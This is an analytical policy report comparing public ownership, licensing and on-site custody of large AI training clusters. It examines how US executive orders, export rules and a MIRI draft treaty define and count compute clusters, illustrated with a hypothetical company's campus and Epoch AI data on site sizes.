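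Only Hammond, MacAskill, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose both publicly owned facilities and a ban on large private training runs. Hogarth's island proposal is similar but sets no size threshold, and Belfield reaches a similar result through chip sales. The other American plans involve government direction, funding or security, none of which requires the government to own chips.

Defining the monopoly by training runs would let companies keep the large data centers that serve their customers, but the state would have to monitor every private cluster capable of a forbidden run. If the state instead owned every cluster above a certain capacity, it would have less to monitor, but it would also take over data centers that had never trained a frontier model. The writers who favor a monopoly mostly don't discuss this choice.

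### Public clusters beside private ones

Supporters of a public option have other aims. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, proposes that the government own and operate some computing infrastructure and develop its own models, so that it gains in-house expertise and depends less on a few suppliers. Private companies would continue to operate, under rules like those for public utilities. Hammond similarly meant the government's own cloud platform to serve as a hedge against corporate power.

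"CERN for AI" often means a public option too, though Sastry and colleagues list Hogarth, Hammond and MAGIC under the same heading. CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and even for some countries, and frontier clusters have now reached a similar point. Researchers could use a shared cluster for clean energy or medical research that companies neglect. Belfield notes that particle physics, unlike frontier AI, has few military uses. Rival governments can share an accelerator without much fear, but if they shared a cluster, each would worry that the other might steal a frontier model.

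Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, likes the idea but gives it a low "policy readiness level" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* because it lacks a detailed plan that companies and governments would see as in their own interest. A monopoly would need such a plan even more, because companies could not ignore a ban the way they can ignore a public cluster they dislike.

The European Union's AI gigafactories are a more concrete version of the public option. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for several sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Public and private investors would share the cost, and anyone else could still build a larger cluster. Even if every chip did the work of three H100s, each site would have only about a fifth of Colossus 2's current capacity. European researchers and companies could do a great deal with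 that, but public authorities would have no control over the largest training runs, which would continue elsewhere.

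## Proposals to license large clusters or place them in official custody

A government can control a large cluster without buying it, by licensing the owner or by stationing officials at the site. Either way, the company still owns the machines, though under the strictest proposals it could do much less with them.

### What a license involves

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposes two licenses, one to develop a highly capable model and one to operate a data center that hosts such models. Northfield, the imaginary company with 500,000 H100-equivalents in Ohio, would need both. A developer that rented chips would need only the first license, but would have to rent from a licensed operator.

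Microsoft proposed licensing data center operators based on the models in their data centers, regardless of the buildings' size, so a huge campus that ran only modest models would be exempt. To decide which models counted, it suggested starting with a training-compute threshold, for which it gave no number, and soon replacing that with a test of what models can do, because better algorithms would make compute a poor guide.

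To get a license, the operator would have to satisfy a new regulator about its cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems, and possibly its compliance with export controls. Once licensed, it would have to share information about threats with the regulator and, for sensitive uses, check who its customers were, as banks do. It might also have to report any computing job that looked like a large training run.

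That last duty would give the regulator a source of information other than the developer. But the regulator would have no such source when the developer owns the data center, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2. Microsoft itself rents computing power to AI developers and had already built a site in Iowa with more than 10,000 GPUs exclusively for OpenAI. It could probably meet the conditions more easily than a new competitor.

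Belfield would build up to licensing gradually, by tightening four duties that governments were beginning to place on AI companies in 2024:

| Duty in 2024 | What it could become |
|---|---|
| Notify the government before a frontier training run | Submit a structured argument that the run is safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and later wait for approval |
| Describe the security of the training process | Meet fixed standards, with help from intelligence agencies at the highest levels |
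| Report large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs | Give auditors continuing usage reports, and later admit inspectors |
| Share the results of safety tests | Wait for a regulator to authorize the model's release |

The security standards would be demanding. The research organization RAND rates security on a five-level scale, and Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs. Belfield also mentioned a way to check the usage reports without seeing the chips' work. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run.

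### Refusing or revoking a license

If the regulator refuses permission before a run starts, Northfield loses time but can use the campus for other work. What should happen is less clear if the regulator withdraws permission five weeks into a two-month run. Belfield would halt the run and perhaps penalize the developer and the data center. Northfield's engineers would then save the partly trained model and stop. Unless the regulator also took the saved file, the company could finish training on another cluster, perhaps in another country.

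Revoking the data center's license could cut off every customer whose software runs there, so a regulator might hesitate to do it over one suspicious run. With Microsoft's two licenses, officials could withdraw permission for the model and leave the data center open.

Belfield's main sanction is to restrict the supply of advanced chips, so that a company that rejected oversight could not accumulate enough for a frontier run. This would worry a company planning its next cluster, but Northfield already has its chips, and they would keep working.

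AI companies have already built their largest clusters, so lawmakers writing a new licensing law would also have to decide whether training could continue while the regulator considered applications. Congress did not face this problem when it opened nuclear power to private owners in 1954, because it could require a license before anyone built a commercial reactor. A long grace period for existing clusters would exempt the next generation of models. If the period ended before the regulator had processed the applications, billions of dollars' worth of equipment could sit idle.

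### Making the developer prove safety

*Taking control* proposes an international monopoly on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and licensing for runs between that limit and a lower "danger threshold", for which it gives no figure. A company planning a run in the licensed range would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Smaller runs would need no permission.

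The paper puts the burden of proof on the developer. It criticizes voluntary company policies under which training continues until testers find a dangerous ability. It compares its approach to nuclear safety, where the builder must show that a plant meets a fixed limit on risk. An AI company might have to show that its model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000.

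The paper acknowledges that experts do not know how to prove that an advanced model is safe. A regulator who applied the test strictly might therefore have to refuse every applicant, which would in effect extend the ban to the licensed tier.

*Taking control* also calls for a "kill switch", a procedure in which officials would watch for danger, raise an alarm, and then tell the developer or its cloud provider to stop. They would rehearse this every few months, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Such drills would measure how quickly a cooperative company can respond, but would reveal little about how a company would respond if it wanted to finish its training run.

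### The US order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires much less of companies. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

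The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary program. A developer that joins can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

The new order applies only to models and does not mention data centers, chips or clusters. A model qualifies because of its abilities, regardless of how much computation went into it. Owning Colossus 2 therefore gives SpaceXAI no duties under the order, whereas the revoked Executive Order 14110 had required reports on large clusters. The new order also gives officials no power to stop a training run.

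Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This is weaker than a prohibition because Congress could still license models. The clause does not address the licensing of facilities.

The program may become less voluntary in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government could use the early-access period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. Outsiders can hardly tell, because the program's rules are secret. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the agencies met their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what they had agreed, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the rules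 were still unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the order and calls for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

### Custody under a draft treaty

The most detailed plan for custody comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility open to international inspectors.

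The largest clusters come first, because they could complete a banned run soonest and are the easiest to find. The last column below uses the draft's own assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization:

| Deadline for monitoring | Clusters above this size (H100-equivalents) | Time for a cluster of exactly this size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | 1,000 | 12 days |
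| Day 100 | 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its group could finish a banned run, or shortly before. Larger clusters in the group could finish much sooner. An owner with 9,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.3 days, but the authorities might not begin monitoring that cluster until Day 10. Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by having governments track clusters of more than 1,000 H100s before the treaty took effect and requiring every owner to report on the first day. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate all their covered clusters, including the smallest.

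On Day 1, domestic officials and foreign inspectors would arrive at Northfield's campus to make sure nobody removed any chips. The campus could keep running existing models for customers while technicians installed cameras and other monitoring equipment. If the authorities could not secure a site, its chips would have to move. A laboratory with 200 chips would have to send them to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

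Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site because owners could bypass the security features of today's chips. They think chips secure enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away. Until then, if inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The draft cites an American precedent for this supervision, the rule that meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

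Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Stopping the run later could be harder. The coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, but the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so either country could block an order to pause one of its own runs. The draft also allows for equipment that could disable chips remotely, but both countries would have to agree to use it. If they disagreed, the other members could turn to sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

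### Who keeps title

Scher and colleagues say that governments need not take ownership of the chips. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned, and the owners of smaller clusters keep title to the chips they send away. Governments may offer to buy chips, or use benefits such as cheap electricity to encourage owners to cooperate. The draft also notes that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

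Northfield would nevertheless lose many of an owner's usual rights. It would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips, and it could scrap broken ones only under supervision. Officials could limit the speed of the chips or the connections between them. Above all, the company could no longer use the campus to train frontier models, which may have been its reason for building it.

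The plan also covers clusters far smaller than the largest. If governments stopped after the first stage, they would have custody only of clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a threshold below 1% of Colossus 2's capacity. That would be much closer to the limited design, but it would not satisfy MIRI, because a private cluster of 1,000 chips could still complete a banned run in 12 days. Like Congress in 1946, Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from making a dangerous thing.

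### Licensing, custody and ownership compared

| | Licensing | Custody | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a run | The regulator orders it, and the company's staff carry it out | Officials on site, if they control the power or the network | The state, through its own staff or a contractor |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the company | The public pays the inspectors, and the company bears any lost business unless the government compensates it | The public pays for the cluster but can charge its users |
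| What happens if the owner refuses | Penalties, an order to halt, and no new chips | Officials enter by force of law and may seize or move the chips | The state takes the cluster and pays compensation, and the owner can sue for more |

Licensing is cheapest for the public. Belfield expects compliance to cost companies only a small fraction of what they spend developing a model. The inspectors in MIRI's plan would also cost little compared with the clusters they watched, and the United States and China would initially fund the coalition's regular budget. The larger expense would be the business companies lost when they could no longer train new models. The draft allows governments to compensate owners but does not promise it, so a company might prefer a forced sale at a fair price to keeping a campus it could barely use.

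The approaches also work differently during a dispute. If Northfield contested a licensing order and kept training, a two-month run might finish before a court ruled. Under custody or ownership, officials could stop the run and let the company appeal afterward.

Custody would give the state much of the power to stop a cluster that ownership would, without the purchase price, but only once officials were inside. If the owner locked them out on the first day, they would need a law that let them in, police to enforce it, and engineers who knew how to shut the machines down safely, whether they had come to guard the cluster or to buy it.

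## How the law can define a computing cluster

Before a government can license, guard or buy the largest clusters, it has to define a cluster in law. Lawmakers have to choose a size threshold and the unit for measuring it, then decide which machines count as one cluster. Owners will find it easiest to get around the definition on that last point, because they can rewire machines or divide them among companies much more easily than they can hide a building.

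### The 2023 definition

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to write a detailed definition and supplied a temporary one. The temporary definition covered any set of machines that was in a single data center, was connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

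The words "single datacenter" excluded machines at different sites, however fast the links between them. But the order did not define a data center, so a campus of eight buildings might have counted as one data center or eight. The cutoff of 10^20 operations per second equals the capacity of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and a cluster that large needs several buildings. If officials had applied the order building by building, an owner with a cluster of H100s just above the cutoff would probably not have had to report it.

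The machines also had to be "transitively connected". If one server has a fast link to a second, and the second has one to a third, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a cable between the first and third. This wording suits real clusters, where data passes through several layers of switches. The order did not specify whether the 100-gigabit figure applied to each cable or to all the cables between two machines. An owner could have replaced one 200-gigabit cable with two 100-gigabit cables and argued that no link was over the limit. Developers are also learning to train models over slower links, which weakens any cutoff based on network speed.

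"Theoretical maximum" meant that owners had to count what their machines could do, as under the 1946 atomic energy law. The phrase "for training AI" was less clear. It could describe any machines capable of training AI or only those used for it, so a data center that ran only inference would count only under the first reading.

A cluster exactly at the cutoff could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the order's separate threshold for reporting a model, in about a month. A developer with half as many chips could complete the same run in about two months, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

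### Which operations to count

The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a precision, so a calculation with 8-bit numbers counted as much as one with 64-bit numbers. It also did not mention sparsity, the zero-skipping shortcut. The number of H100s needed to reach the cutoff depends heavily on both:

| Method of counting | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 10^20 |
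|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 1,979 | 51,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 51,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,000 |

The word "operation" is also open to argument. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third in a single step, which chipmakers count as two operations. If an owner counted it as one, their cluster would not reach the cutoff at 16-bit precision until it had 202,000 H100s, eight times the lowest figure in the table.

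Whether Colossus 1, with its roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, exceeded the cutoff depended on the numerical precision used to measure it. Its capacity was about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, 1% below the cutoff, and nearly double the cutoff at 8-bit. The order's text probably supported the higher count, since a chip's theoretical maximum is its speed in its fastest mode. The owner's lawyer could have argued that only modes suitable for "training AI" should count, but developers can train with 8-bit numbers too. Scher and colleagues call 8-bit training at 50% utilization optimistic but realistic.

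Export officials have a unit that avoids most of this trouble. Total processing performance, or TPP, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 the two precisions then give almost the same answer:

16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The order's cutoff, read at 16-bit precision, would be 1.6 billion TPP, or about 101,000 H100s whichever precision officials used. The industry already knows the unit, because companies applying for a license to export AI chips must state the total TPP of each item, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. If a chip runs more than twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, its TPP is higher at the shorter length. A law would have to say which mode to use, and the highest score is the obvious choice.

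### The 2024 proposal and the end of the order

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but specified that owners would measure capacity without sparsity and count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. The bureau still did not name a numerical precision, so the cutoff could be either 101,000 or 51,000 H100s.

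The proposal raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data center. The higher threshold would exclude clusters with slower internal links, but without the shared-location requirement, officials could count several buildings, or even several distant campuses, as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

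Taken literally, the new wording might have covered too much. Large cloud companies connect their data centers with very fast long-distance lines, and a chain of such lines could have made a company's entire network count as a single cluster. The chain could even have run through a line shared with a competitor. The text required "data center networking", which a company could have argued meant only the network inside a site, but the bureau did not define the phrase.

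Every quarter, companies would have had to tell the bureau about any cluster above the cutoff that they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. Advance notice would be even more useful to a government that intended to own such clusters, since it could settle who would own a cluster before a company had spent billions of dollars on a building. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds for models and clusters.

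The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind it in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

### What US rules define now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's current export rules define a "supercomputer" as a computing system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 67 trillion operations per second at either precision, so about 1,500 H100s would meet the 64-bit threshold.

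This definition specifies the numerical precisions it covers, which removes the main ambiguity in the 2023 order. It also uses an imaginary box to determine which machines count together. The box corresponds to about 6,400 square feet of floor with racks six and a half feet high. It can include empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors, so officials don't have to decide where one data center ends and the next begins. An owner could stay under the limit only by spreading the machines across a much bigger hall, which would require longer cables and slow communication.

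However, this definition was written for export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a control on items meant for supercomputers in or bound for China. An American company can own any number of supercomputers at home. The cutoff is also far too low for the ownership proposals, since Colossus 2 has nearly a thousand times the capacity of 1,500 H100s.

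Older export rules show how quickly such a definition can become outdated. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the legal threshold for a supercomputer from 195 million theoretical operations per second. One H100 performs about five million times that many 16-bit operations per second. In 2006 the government replaced the unit. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that officials chose to measure 64-bit arithmetic because they considered it most meaningful for the machines that mattered most to national security. That was reasonable for the scientific computing of the time, but AI developers mostly use shorter numbers, so a designer could build an excellent AI chip that handled 64-bit numbers slowly.

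### MIRI's definition

MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", defined as one with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips. The 2023 order's cutoff for computing power was about 6,300 times higher at 16-bit precision.

The memory test sets the limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Fourteen chips with 96 gigabytes each would exceed it even if they were much slower than H100s. Scher and colleagues included this test to prevent secret distributed training, in which many small groups of chips could train one model together. The memory cap limits the size of the model that each unmonitored group can hold.

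The draft also joins its conditions with "or", where the order used "and". Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Because the bandwidth is added up, replacing one fast cable with several slow ones doesn't evade the rule. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so a hobbyist with a good home connection is unlikely to exceed it by accident.

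Because location alone is enough, three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if no cable connects them. The servers might belong to three unrelated companies that rent space from the same landlord. Covering them would be a small burden under a custody plan, since all three companies could keep their chips, subject to monitoring, but it would be hard to justify under public ownership, where each would lose its property because of its neighbors.

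The cutoff is so low because MIRI wants to stop dangerous training by anyone, while the order was meant to keep the government informed about what a few large companies were doing. Even 16 H100s could reach the treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues also wanted to spare hobbyists, few of whom own that many chips. They thought lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce, but that a limit of eight H100-equivalents might eventually be necessary.

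They expected the limit to change in either case. The head of the treaty's technical body could change it immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. An ownership law might need a slower procedure, because a sudden change in the limit could require the government to buy a data center.

### Other measures of size

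Electric power is easier to measure than computing capacity, and a meter reading does not depend on numerical precision. The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. At Colossus 2's ratio of about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, 100 megawatts would support about 118,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the cutoff in the 2023 order. But if the next generation of chips did twice as much work per watt, 100 megawatts would support about 236,000.

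The 2025 order offers companies faster permits and financial support for data centers that meet this definition, so they have reason to show that they qualify. If qualifying meant losing the data center, they would have an incentive to avoid it. An owner might convert an old factory or bitcoin mine and argue that its existing electricity supply was not a *new* load. The local utility's meters would also not record power from turbines on the site.

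The same order offers benefits to projects with at least $500 million in committed capital spending. Colossus 2 cost roughly $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and equipment, so $500 million would pay for about 15,000. Officials can check spending in company accounts, but much of it goes on land, cooling and power. An owner might also lease the chips or spread the purchases over several years, and a fixed sum buys more capacity as chips become cheaper. Officials could use a spending test to decide which projects to examine, but it would be a poor way to decide which clusters the state should own.

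An inspector can count chips by walking through the building, but a new chip may do the work of several old ones, so owners could stay below a limit of 100,000 chips by buying better ones. The US government considered counting processors when it changed its computer export rules in 2006. According to the Federal Register, this and the other alternatives raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Weighting each chip by its speed would stop owners from avoiding the limit with better chips, but the limit would again be a measure of computing capacity.

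A limit on a company's total compute is harder to evade by dividing machines among sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* set such a limit, allowing exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient without an individual license. That is about 1,700 H100s, regardless of how many buildings they go to. The exception came from the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which Commerce officials told the bureau's staff not to enforce, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. A 2026 draft would have based export approvals partly on how much computing power each user requested, but the government withdrew it, PYMNTS reported.

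Company totals make sense for export controls, where officials decide how much one buyer can have, but they work badly for public ownership. A cloud company might have 200,000 H100-equivalents spread over a hundred cities, with no site suitable for frontier training, and a law based on that total would not identify which buildings the government should take.

The law could rank clusters instead of setting a fixed size threshold. If the state owned the ten largest, the cutoff would rise automatically as companies built bigger ones, and the state could easily keep its promise to take only the largest. But a company building the eleventh-largest cluster could lose it because the owner of the tenth shut down half its machines, and no company could tell whether its cluster was in the top ten without knowing what all its competitors had installed.

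The state would also have to decide what to do with clusters that fell down the list. If it had bought Colossus 1, the record holder in 2024, it would now own a facility far smaller than Colossus 2. It could sell such a facility, keep it as a public option or let the number of state-owned clusters grow. A law based on ranking would also still have to define a cluster, since an owner could move down the list by having officials count one campus as several.

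### When separate machines count as one

An aggregation rule sets out when officials should count machines together. For neighboring buildings, the simplest rule is to count everything on one campus under the same owner or operator, whether or not cables connect the buildings. Epoch AI counts data centers in roughly this way. The rule will sometimes combine buildings that do unrelated work, but owners would gain little by disconnecting buildings before an inspection. The law would still need a maximum distance between buildings, or companies could avoid the rule by dividing a campus with a road and a separately owned strip of land.

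Measuring distance doesn't help define a cluster spread across linked campuses. Suppose Northfield had 40,000 H100s at each of three linked sites in Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky. At 16-bit precision, the three sites together would exceed the 2023 order's cutoff, but no site would exceed it alone. Officials could add them together whenever the links reached a certain speed, as under the 2024 proposal, or only when the sites worked on one training run. A test based on link speed might count ordinary cloud networks as huge clusters. A test based on use would be more accurate, but the sites might count as one cluster in March and three in April, and ownership of a building can't sensibly change every month. Licensing the joint training run would probably be more practical than buying all three sites.

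Affiliated companies create another gap. Northfield could place each building in a separate subsidiary, so that each would possess only part of the cluster. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, a law firm's commentary on the 2024 proposal, notes that the bureau did not mention subsidiaries of US persons.

Lawmakers could borrow a test from the export rules for encryption products. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a foreign company as a US subsidiary if an American company holds at least 25% of its voting shares and nobody else holds as much. It does the same if the American company runs the foreign one under an exclusive management contract, if most of the foreign company's directors also sit on the American company's board, or if the American company can appoint most of the foreign company's board or its chief operating officer.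 A similar rule for clusters would group Northfield's subsidiaries together even if outside investors held most of the shares. It might miss a joint venture among three equal partners, because none holds more shares than the others and they could divide the management too.

Rented machines can count toward the owner's total or the user's. OpenAI uses the Abilene site, but Oracle owns it. The 2023 order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, without specifying whether renting counted as possession. For public ownership, counting each machine once, at the facility where it stands, makes the most sense because the state would be buying the facility. This method would miss a developer that rented 40,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies, so the state would also need those companies to report their biggest customers.

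A 2023 White House order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own test, a model counted only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the order's cutoff. A foreign developer could therefore have avoided a report by renting a slightly smaller cluster for a few extra days.

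Northfield's original campus in Ohio shows how much these choices matter. Suppose its 500,000 H100-equivalents stand in eight buildings with 62,500 in each. The cables inside each building carry 400 gigabits per second and the cables between buildings carry 200. The power and cost figures below use Colossus 2's ratios:

| Definition | How it would apply to Northfield's campus |
|---|---|
| 2023 order | Over the cutoff if the campus is one data center; if each building is a data center, under at 16-bit and over at 8-bit |
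| 2024 proposal | Eight clusters if officials judge each cable separately, each under at 16-bit and over at 8-bit |
| Export rules' "supercomputer" | Over, unless the racks stand unusually far apart, but relevant only to exports |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Over, at about 31,000 times the limit |
| More than 100 megawatts | Over as a campus, at about 420 megawatts; under as single buildings, at about 53 |
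| At least $500 million | Over either way, at about $16 billion for the campus or $2 billion per building |
| Company's total compute | At least 500,000 H100-equivalents, plus any at Northfield's other sites |
| Ten largest clusters | Probably a candidate as a campus, but much less likely as eight separate buildings |

Under the 2024 proposal, Northfield could turn its eight clusters into one by installing faster cables, without buying more chips. It could reverse the change just as easily. A government that planned to take ownership would be safer counting the TPP of all chips under common control on a campus, regardless of network speed.

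## How many clusters a size cutoff would catch, and how a government would find them

No public register lists the world's AI clusters. Researchers compile their own lists from company announcements, permits and satellite images, but these lists are incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025, which held an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. It includes only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

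Epoch AI has since replaced that dataset with one that tracks individual data centers. In November 2025 the new dataset covered 13 American sites, which Epoch AI estimated held about 15% of the world's AI compute. A year later it covered 99 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share at 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

### Sites above each cutoff

The first two rows below sum Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates for June 2026. The last row comes from its November list of the largest sites.

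| Cutoff (H100-equivalents) | Known sites above it | Known owners | Combined compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (June) | 39 | 10, plus the unidentified owners of four sites | 7.7 million | About 31%, with many sites missing |
| 100,000 (June) | 25 | 9, plus the unidentified owner of one site | 6.8 million | About 27% |
| 1,000,000 (November) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 million | Under 8% |

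The shares are rough because the world total is uncertain. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch AI's notes on the June figures, puts it at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March. For September, Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 13.9 million at the tracked sites. Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44% of the world's compute that month, which implies a total of about 32 million. The table assumes 25 million for June and at least 32 million for November.

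The count of clusters above 10,000 is certainly far too low. Epoch AI mostly lists American sites only if they will eventually reach about 100 megawatts, or roughly 118,000 H100-equivalents. In September, about 18 million H100-equivalents were outside its list. At 50,000 per site, they would fill more than 350 sites. No one can work out the real number from public data, and a government that chose a cutoff of 10,000 would not know in advance how many facilities it had promised to take.

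The count above 100,000 is more reliable, but it will also have missed some clusters. At least four more sites were due to pass that size by the end of August.

In November the five largest known sites ranged from 769,000 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and each had a different owner: SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A law meant to take only a handful of facilities would have needed a cutoff of roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents.

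### Owners and countries

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon owned 18 of the 25 sites above 100,000. Epoch AI estimates that these four companies and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* A regulator could therefore learn about most of the large sites by questioning five companies.

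Public ownership used to be much more common. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Companies held about 40% of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues counted that year, and 80% by 2025. Companies' best systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones.

Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about three quarters of world capacity as of March 2025 and China had 15%. Of the 25 sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, 23 were in the United States, one was in Malaysia and one, Alibaba's Zhangbei site, was in China. Epoch AI had put Zhangbei at about 130,000, but by September its estimate was about 32,000. That would leave 24 sites above 100,000, none of them in China.

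Only three of the 86 sites Epoch AI tracked in September were Chinese. This probably reflects gaps in the evidence more than the number of large clusters in China, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes it to the limits of open sources. An American ownership law would cover nearly all the known large clusters, but an international agreement could not rely on the same list.

### What a 2023 cutoff catches now

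Executive Order 14110's cutoff was about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. No known site was that large in October 2023. In August 2024 the largest known site, a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 reached about 100,000 that September. Epoch AI's June data show five sites at or above that size by the end of June 2025, 11 by the end of the year, and 25 by June 2026. At the order's 8-bit cutoff of about 51,000, the June 2026 count would be 34.

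The leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Builders used 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. Growth has since sped up, since a record that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even at the slower rate, the 37 months from October 2023 to November 2026 make a large difference:

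2.5^(37/12) ≈ 17

101,000 × 17 ≈ 1.7 million H100-equivalents

The original cutoff of 101,000 was above every known site in 2023. If it had kept pace with the frontier, it would now be about 1.7 million, still above every known site. Left at 101,000, it has roughly the effect that a cutoff of 6,000 would have had in 2023.

Faster chips also make a facility of that size less unusual. In November 2026 Meta's Aiken site had about 58,300 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* counts as 147,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 40,000 B300s are enough to cross the 2023 line. Aiken was below the line, at 78,000 H100-equivalents, until that month's expansion.

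Many of the sites now above the cutoff do ordinary commercial work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Google divides its compute among Google DeepMind, its other internal uses and its cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. A state that took every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore be renting computing power to many businesses that had never trained a frontier model. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, the 25 sites would be worth more than $200 billion.

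The cutoff could rise on a schedule, but officials would need to correct the schedule often. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of new AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Officials would have set the cutoff too high if they had extrapolated from the surge, or too low if they had used the earlier trend in record sites.

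### Sales records and customer checks

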